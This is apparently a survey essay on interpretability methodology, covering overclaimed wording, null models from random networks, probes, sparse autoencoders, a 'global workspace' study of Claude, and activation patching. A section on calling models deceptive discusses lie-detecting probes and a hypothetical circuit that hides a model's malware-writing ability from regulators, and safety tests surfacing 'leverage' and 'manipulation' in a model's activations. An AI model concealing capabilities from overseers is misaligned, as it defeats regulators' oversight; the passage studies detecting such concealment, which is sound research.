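Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common such wording is. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main rating under human oversight. It placed each claim's method and wording separately on the ladder. For example, activation patching counted as intervention, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual wording.

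By this rating, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support. The wording was one level too high in 41.1% of cases and two levels too high in 12.4%, typically where a paper reported a successful probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was practically the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so the need to save space in abstracts probably doesn't explain the missing qualifications. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

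These numbers are not very stable. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, and without the search tools and human oversight of the main rating, the figure fell to 41.9%. That rerun was part of a comparison in which seven language models rated the same claims. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording in only about a third of the claims, and even then they may have agreed partly because they were trained on the same papers.

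The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", the verb that causes much of the trouble. Its rating instructions treat the word as counterfactual, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A paper that reports a successful probe and writes "encodes" therefore overclaims by two levels under the instructions but not at all under the checklist. The instructions also ignore hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". If phrases like "the circuit" are read only as names for whatever the authors found, the overall figure falls from 53.5% to 47.0%.

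The study therefore measures how a hasty reader might take the words, as Joshi and colleagues intended. They warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used to calibrate the ratings claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods alone could not establish that, but several other groups have replicated its results. Still, policymakers often have only the abstract to go on, and they can hardly be expected to know that "encodes" sometimes means "is decodable from".

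### Stating the assumptions

A claim at the right level can still depend on unstated assumptions. A change in output after patching a head supports a claim about how the network normally works only if, among other things, the patch didn't activate another pathway that is usually inactive. Lin and Liu (2026) object in *Position* that papers often report a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, where they should defend such an assumption. A high score may fit another mechanism just as well as the proposed one.

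Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods, and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover different methods, and a single person coded them, so the result is weak evidence of how common such sections are across the field.

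In a larger check, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and again found no section on assumptions. Abstracts don't have sections, so this result was almost inevitable, and it is odd that Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement). They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers offered a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

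The audit can also miss a test of an assumption when the paper has no section about that assumption. Lin and Liu record Wang and colleagues' paper on name completion as containing no test that could have counted against its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would expose gaps in their circuit, and they reported finding some.

Lin and Liu's proposed rule doesn't depend much on these counts. They want a paper's abstract to state whether the claim is causal and, if it is, what strategy supports it. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section and give, for each important one, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or at least a finding that would count against it. It would also have to discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. The rule follows the practice in econometrics, where a researcher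 who claims that a policy caused an outcome normally states the assumptions at the start, so that economists who disagree about the cause can see what they disagree about.

Authors might paste in a standard list of assumptions and carry on as before. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and leave it to reviewers to tell serious statements from perfunctory ones. Listing the assumptions would have been useful at least for the name-completion circuit. One assumption on Lin and Liu's list is that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits. But when Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, backup heads took over, which shows that interventions on this model can activate parallel circuits.

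### A direction and what it stands for

Nouns cause as much trouble as the verbs discussed so far. Researchers who report an "honesty feature" may mean a direction in activation space or honesty itself. Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as curves, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

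Separating vehicle from content makes it easier to see what a study has found. A researcher may have identified a vehicle, because changing a direction reliably changes the output, but have only a vague idea of its content. Or there may be good evidence that a model uses information such as the user's age, though nobody knows where the model stores it.

Theories of content are meant to explain why a vehicle represents one thing and not another. In one family of theories, this depends on the information the vehicle carries and how the system uses it. Information alone isn't enough, because a direction that activates for cats also carries information about fur, whiskers and photographs taken indoors. For the direction to represent cats, the system must also use the information in a way that makes sense if it is about cats. In a rival family, content depends on whether the relations among the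 vehicles mirror the relations among the things they represent, as with a map and a city. Williams and colleagues describe how the philosopher Harding turned some of these ideas into tests for language models. She concluded, among other things, that a popular way of erasing a property from a model's activations can't distinguish the supposed content from a confounding one.

Joshi and colleagues show how easily this confusion arises. If a researcher finds a direction by comparing honest statements with dishonest ones, and the honest ones also happen to be more formal, the label "formality" fits the direction as well as "honesty" does. The researcher can say only that the direction lines up with honesty on those examples. To claim more, they would need casual honest statements and formal dishonest ones.

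Before calling a direction "honesty", a researcher should check that it tracks honesty on new kinds of text and when the things that usually accompany honesty are absent. Changing the direction should also make the model more or less honest without altering much else. No test can rule out everything else the direction might represent, but passing these gives stronger evidence for the name than a single comparison does.

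### How automatic labels earn their scores

A sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than people have time to inspect, so researchers often have a language model label each one with a short description, such as "mentions of legal disputes". They then score each description by how well it predicts when the feature activates on passages that weren't used to write it.

Joshi and colleagues classify such a score as evidence of association. The description separated text that activates the feature from other text in the test, but the feature may not affect what the model does, and another description might score as well. For example, "formal writing" might do nearly as well as "legal disputes" if most of the formal passages in the test came from court cases. Features from networks with random weights can also get high scores.

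The mix of passages in the test matters too. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in a thousand, and its label, "legal disputes", correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. The label would score very well in a test with equal numbers of both. But in ordinary text, the feature would be inactive on about 98% of the passages that fit the label, so a reader who took the label to mean that the feature responds to legal disputes in general would be badly misled.

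### Calling a model deceptive

Labels such as "deception" raise a further difficulty, because philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. Williams and colleagues point out that a model could therefore deceive only if it had something like intentions, and lie only if it had beliefs and could make assertions. It is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models meet these conditions. Much false text, including fiction, jokes, role play and honest mistakes, involves no deception, so a probe that separates truthful from untruthful statements may be responding to any of these instead.

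Work on models' "beliefs" has run into this problem. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that existing probes of this sort generalised poorly. They also argued that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide behaviour in ways that suit its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions that tested whether the directions found by probes affected the model's outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

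Under one weaker definition that some people prefer, a model deceives if it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead users, whatever is going on inside it. This avoids the argument about intentions, but whether the model is deceptive then depends only on its outputs and their effects on users. Activations might help predict such answers, but they would no longer be evidence of a hidden intention, which is what most people hope to find when they look inside a model for deception.

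Even when a circuit is correctly labeled deceptive, researchers still have to decide whether to remove it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third responds to a description of severe chest pain by directing the user to emergency care without offering a diagnosis. A method for detecting concealment might flag all three as deceptive, though presumably only the first should be removed.

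### A "global workspace" in language models

The most ambitious recent use of mental vocabulary is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which a team at Anthropic published in July. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel without our being aware of them. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processors.

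What the team measured is much more specific. If someone makes a tiny change to the residual stream *h*ₗ at layer *l* and position *t*, the final layer changes slightly at that position and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the rate of each change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

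They then multiply an activation by *J*ₗ and pass the result through the model's usual output step. This "Jacobian lens" gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later on. Each token in the vocabulary therefore has a direction of its own at each layer, and the team calls the activations that a few such directions can build up the "J-space". (How many directions to allow is, they admit, somewhat arbitrary.)

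The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. When they replaced "ant" with "spider" in the J-space during a question about the number of legs, the model's answer changed from 6 to 8. They then gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activations. Suppressing it left fluent speech and other routine abilities largely intact but made complex reasoning harder.

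These are good results about interventions, but descriptions of them vary in strength. According to the paper's introduction, the model "struggles" with more complex internal reasoning without the J-space. According to Anthropic's companion post, the model has "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a stronger claim and sounds like a medical diagnosis.

The word "workspace" did lead to useful experiments. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In it, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory note that information enters the human workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way, and ask whether the same happens in the model. In later analyses, ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers, but the J-space quickly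 settled on one reading. The two neuroscientists also suggest adapting a test of whether people can link two events across a delay. Preliminary results indicate that suppressing the J-space makes it harder for the model to predict a word from one that came much earlier, but not from the word just before.

But the label also implies features that nobody has found in the model. Dehaene and Naccache list several differences between the model and the brain, including the model's lack of the self-sustaining loops of activity that maintain the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues state that they don't claim to have found the theory's full architecture, in which separate processors compete for entry to the workspace, but the title of their paper doesn't include this reservation.

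Another response, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, helps to show how much of the title the evidence supports. It distinguishes a privileged *set* of representations, which the model can report and reason with, from a unified *stream*, in which those representations share mechanisms and influence one another. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing, for instance, might all be available for report but use separate mechanisms. A *workspace* in the theory's sense would also connect specialised modules and broadcast to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. They also point out that the lens selects directions with a large effect on later output, so the wide influence of these directions inside the network is less surprising than it looks.

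The vocabulary is another source of distortion, because it has separate tokens for "dog", "DOG" and "chien" but may have none for "sheepdog". This makes it hard to say how much the supposed workspace can hold. The team first estimated about 25 active concepts at once, but many of these overlapped, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, prefers the plainer terms "cognitive space" and "working memory". He considered whether the model might answer without reasoning in steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general notion of Frenchness with a notion of capital cities and arrive at Paris directly. But in the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate country changed the answer much more than swapping the capital did, which is hard to explain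 if the model skips the intermediate step. His team reproduced the core findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in this way and has no strong opinion on whether that amounts to a global workspace.

For many readers, the label matters because of its connection with consciousness. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, what an experience feels like. Gurnee and colleagues write only about access and take no position on experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of access would leave nothing further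 to explain, so for them the finding comes close to the central question. Butlin and colleagues call it the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but are highly uncertain whether the models experience anything. The two groups disagree about how access relates to experience, which no experiment in Gurnee and colleagues' paper tests.

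A similar caution applies to individual words in the J-space. In safety tests, the lens found "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", which Gurnee and colleagues describe as strategic deliberations and emotional reactions. The lens establishes that, across many contexts, the activation for "panic" tends to make the model more likely to say that word. The model might be in a state that works like panic, or it might have recognised panic in the situation it is reading about. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. The hypothesis that the model itself is in a panic-like state can be tested, since a direction for that state should be only fairly weakly active when the model reads about someone else's panic.

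## Comparing a finding with results from random networks

In 2009, the neuroscientist Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs.

The error was to run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. An analysis of a brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one separately. If researchers call a voxel active when chance alone would produce so strong a result only 5% of the time, then about 500 of 10,000 voxels in dead tissue will count as active. To correct for multiple comparisons, researchers require stronger evidence from each test when they run more tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction,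 divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 10,000 tests would lower it from 5% to 0.0005%.

Interpretability researchers also search through thousands of neurons, heads and directions. Unlike Bennett, they can make the equivalent of a dead salmon whenever they like, by giving a network random weights.

### Film reviews and an untrained BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer they computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each correlated with the sentence being positive or negative. Some did at the 5% threshold. A probe trained on the same activations also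 predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons guards against chance correlations but doesn't explain the probe's success. The correlations were individually weak, and the researchers, who deliberately left out the correction, don't expect them to survive one. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, for instance, about 30 of the 600 tests would pass by luck. The probe's success probably isn't luck. Even a random network turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different lists of numbers, so the average over a sentence still depends on its words, and a probe can learn which patterns in these averages go with good reviews. Sentiment can be decoded even from an untrained BERT, so decoding it doesn't show that BERT has learned to represent it.

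To support a claim about what a network has learned, researchers therefore need to compare the method's performance on that network with its performance on one that has learned nothing, rather than with chance.

### Saliency maps after the weights are gone

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for the maps that supposedly show which pixels matter to an image classifier. They replaced the weights of a trained classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

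A map that depends on what the network learned should change as randomising the network's layers erases that learning. Maps made from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced much the same picture of a bird however many layers the team randomised.

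The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right, which they could do only by memorising them. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

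Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced pictures very similar to those of the methods that failed. People understandably found such maps convincing, since the edges of a bird are roughly where they would expect a bird classifier to look.

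These failures depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. One likely reason for the earlier failures is that a photograph with a single prominent object leaves little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. A plausible map of an ordinary photograph is still poor evidence about the classifier, but the original result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation ignores the classifier in every setting.

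### Control tasks for probes

With probes there is another worry, which is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a task that has no connection to language. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. They reasoned that a probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is

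selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes built from small neural networks, and more selective.

Selectivity can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached about 94% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging but also 74% on random tags. The 20-point difference made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the team's other experiments indicated the opposite. The team questioned the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. The labels are random, but every occurrence of a word gets the same one, so a probe can learn the label for "dog" from activations that identify the word. High accuracy on random tags may therefore mean that the activations preserve the identity of words very well.

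In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) suggested replacing accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising many arbitrary labels makes the message long, so a probe that does this scores poorly, and researchers don't have to adjust the probe's size by hand to get a sensible result.

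Recent work designs controls to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control measures this effect by giving all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so position alone can't explain their scores.

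### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether automatic labels for SAE features score better on trained networks than on random ones. They trained SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on randomised versions of each model, including one with the model's weights from before training. They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels.

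For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random networks with only one layer. When the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance. The labels' scores seem to depend more on whether the network treats a word consistently than on whether it has been trained.

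The features from the trained and random networks differed, however. Many of those from random networks activated on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which made them very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues detected a difference that the standard scores did not show, using a fairly crude measure of how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, whereas features from the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

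It would also be wrong to say that the SAEs found nothing in the random networks. Text has real structure, because any given passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Suppose a word vector *x* is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary *D*, so that *x* = *Dz* and *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

which is the same sparse *z* with a different dictionary. An SAE can recover the structure on the far side of the random layer and be right about it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and their toy experiments suggest that random layers might also make their inputs look sparser. Chess provides a useful contrast, since an important concept such as a fork need not be rare in the way that most words are. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained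 on chess than from random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which dictionary an SAE learns by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak.

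These near-ties are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. In several of them, the baseline is an SAE whose dictionary directions start out random but can move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays above 0.8. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction at the 0.8 limit could have a similarity of 0.6 to whatever training was pulling it towards. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, editing scores fell to about 0.6, and in another SAE design the share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The test of predicting a concept from a single feature is stronger evidence against SAEs, because an SAE with completely fixed directions matched a normal one at 0.70. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will line up with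 any given concept by chance.

A separate experiment in the same paper used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAE designs reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions.

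### Running the test

The *Dead Salmons* team turn the comparison into a formal test, as part of a larger argument for treating explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher chooses a null model and a number that measures the strength of the finding, such as a probe's accuracy. They then create *B* random versions of the null model, repeat the whole analysis on each one, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

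The added 1s count the trained network's result as one of the draws. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its result would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1).

Repeating the whole analysis on random networks includes repeating the researcher's choices. If a researcher tried 12 layers and reported the best result, they should do the same for each random network. This also accounts for multiple comparisons, because each random network then has the same number of chances to produce a good result by luck.

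Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 88% accuracy, on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each of 20 random networks. These probes average 71% accuracy, and none gets above 75%, so *p* = (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The original probe is 38 points better than a coin toss but only 17 points better than the average probe on a random network, so more than half of its advantage over a coin toss can be obtained without training the network.

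The researcher should report both numbers, because *p* would still be 1/21 if the probe had scored 76%. That is also the smallest *p* possible with 20 random networks. Someone who tested 12 layers separately and applied Bonferroni's correction would need *p* to be about 0.004, which requires about 240 random networks.

*Dead Salmons* ran the test on real models, using 100 random networks each time. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on the trained BERT did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random BERTs at any layer. On part-of-speech tagging, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

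Another experiment revisited the well-known claim that language models contain a kind of world map, which rests on the finding that a probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null model kept the trained word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised everything after them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This dropped to 38% by the last random layer, while probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the null. The model does learn something about geography in its later layers, but much of the information is already in the word vectors.

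The paper's claim that a test against fully random weights leaves no dead salmons is too strong, because with a threshold of 5%, up to one random network in 20 will still pass.

### Which null model to use

Full randomisation is only one option, and the null models that the *Dead Salmons* team list are useful for different questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
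| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Could an untrained network give this result? |
| One block with new random weights | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the inputs | Would the analysis find a pattern where there is none? |
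| Early checkpoint (weights saved early in training) | The architecture and some of the learning | Did the network already have this before it became good at the task? |

A test supports a claim only if its null model suits that claim. The sentiment probe on the untrained BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because its accuracy should drop to about 50% once the labels are unrelated to the sentences. Passing would show that the probe found a real pattern, but not that training created it. Rotating the activations is a sensible check on the claim that a particular neuron detects curves, but it doesn't change the accuracy an ordinary linear probe can reach, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

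An early training checkpoint is often the most demanding comparison. A trained network beats a random one at almost anything to do with language, so a supposed "reasoning" direction might pass a comparison with a random network just because the trained network has learned grammar. If a checkpoint that writes grammatical sentences but can't yet reason gives an equally strong result, the label is wrong. Limited compute is seldom a good reason to skip these checks, since several need at most one extra pass through the network and none requires retraining the model.

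### What a finding can pass without showing

If a result is stronger in a trained network than in random networks, the architecture and inputs alone are unlikely to have produced it. The comparison doesn't show that the network uses the information or that the label is right. An "honesty" probe that actually detects formality may well score higher on a trained network than on a random one, because the trained network represents formality better. The same caution applies to causal methods, since researchers have also fitted high-level causal explanations to random networks.

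An attribution method can depend on a network's weights and still be unable to answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. It is linear, roughly, if its scores for a sum of simpler models equal the sums of its scores for each of them.

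If a lender's model uses only income and gives one applicant 60 points when the average is 50, the method must give income a score of +10, because the method is complete. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, but can't learn this from the +10. The model's output could be either rising or falling with income at the applicant's level and still be 60 there, with an average of 50, because the average depends mostly on the points other applicants get.

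More generally, the theorem shows that for any attribution score and any pattern of behaviour close to the input, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore has no basis for doing better than random guessing about whether the model would reward or penalise a higher income.

This holds only when the question is about how the model behaves near the input, and when the possible models are flexible enough to behave differently there than elsewhere, as neural networks are. If the applicant knew that the lender's model was a straight line, and that they earned more than average, the +10 would mean that extra income helps. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most networks in practice.

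*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions. If a model's output depends on even one group of correlated inputs, separate scores for each input can't represent it properly, but scores for whole groups can. If the loan applicant has access to the model, they can get an answer more easily by running it again with a slightly higher income.

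## Changing a network's internals and reading the result

Researchers with access to a network's internals can change any intermediate value it computes and see how the output changes, much as a loan applicant might rerun a lender's model with a higher income. This gives them evidence at the intervention level of the causal ladder. The conclusions they can draw depend on which part they changed, what they replaced it with and how they scored the output.

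### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating components one by one wouldn't answer this very well, because a component may matter for several reasons. It might handle English text, recognise a statement about a place or look up the fact. Activation patching separates these roles with a second prompt that differs in only one respect. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of statement, whereas an Italian version changes only the language.

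The experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and saves its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and record the output. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again but overwrite one component's output with the saved value from the clean run, and let the later layers compute as usual. Repeating this last run for every component shows which ones matter.

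Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised score that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Here, copying one activation restored three quarters of the difference in results between the prompts.

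The score can mislead because the same value can result from raising the logit for "Rome", lowering the one for "Paris" or both. Even a patch that damages the model can raise the score. If the damage makes the two logits equal, the difference rises from −1 to 0 and the patch scores 0.25, although it restored no knowledge of the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The score is also unstable when the clean and corrupted prompts give similar results. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 2.9, a patch that brings the difference to 3.1 scores 2. Barez and colleagues note that such scores can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, and cite a newer version that stays within it.

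A component can matter even if it has a low score. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a component that makes the model answer with a country does the same thing in both runs, so copying its activation from one run to the other changes nothing.

### Restoring a part and damaging a part

The Colosseum experiment restores a component in a corrupted run. A researcher can also damage a component in a clean run by overwriting its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring "denoising" and damaging "noising", and stress that the two aren't symmetric.

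Two toy networks illustrate the difference. In each, parts *A* and *B* are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the network answers correctly when *C* is 1.

| Network | Restore *A* alone, so that *B* stays at 0 | Damage *A* alone, so that *B* stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = *A* or *B* | *C* rises from 0 to 1 | *C* stays at 1 |
| *C* = *A* and *B* | *C* stays at 0 | *C* falls from 1 to 0 |

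Someone who only damages parts will wrongly conclude that neither *A* nor *B* matters in the "or" network, and someone who only restores parts will wrongly conclude the same about the "and" network. Real transformers contain both arrangements. Two heads that can do the same job behave like "or", while a head that needs the output of an earlier one behaves like "and".

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both tests and combining the circuits they find. This is a clear improvement, though patching one part at a time in both directions can still miss causes. If *C* is 1 exactly when at least two of three parts are 1, restoring or damaging any single part leaves *C* unchanged. The researcher has to patch parts in pairs, and a large network has a great many pairs.

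Researchers often describe restoring as a test of sufficiency and damaging as a test of necessity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, labels its patching modes this way. Whether a part counts as sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. The neuron therefore passes the test of sufficiency, although it would be useless without the head. Damaging parts one at a time identifies the neuron, the head and both words as necessary.

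For a whole circuit *S*, Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (performance with *S* replaced) / (performance of the full model)

sufficiency = (performance with everything outside *S* replaced) / (performance of the full model)

In the "or" network, *A* alone has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. The pair *A* and *B* scores 1 on both, but it fails another common requirement, minimality. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) state that removing any part of a circuit should make its behaviour match the full model's less well, but this circuit matches equally well if only *A* or only *B* is removed. No circuit in this network is necessary, sufficient and minimal at once. Barez and colleagues observe that real circuits rarely meet all three requirements. Redundant components are one reason.

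### Later layers that make up for a loss

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had caused GPT-2 small to develop spare heads for the name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers one at a time and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in language models trained without dropout, which casts doubt on the earlier guess. They also found that late MLP layers tend to push down whichever token is most likely. This might produce some compensation by itself, because these layers push down less when an ablation has weakened the leading token.

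When later layers compensate for an ablated component, the component looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda report that later layers restored about 70% of the lost effect in the Hydra experiments. If a head normally raises the right answer's logit by 2 and later layers restore 1.4 when it is ablated, the measured effect is only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda find this reassuring because the remaining effect is usually still visible.

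In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of a single task. The rest of the model usually made up for only part of a head's effect, but the amount varied a great deal from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original effect. In those cases, removing a helpful head improves the output, so the head appears harmful. Researchers therefore can't correct for the compensation by assuming a fixed 70%.

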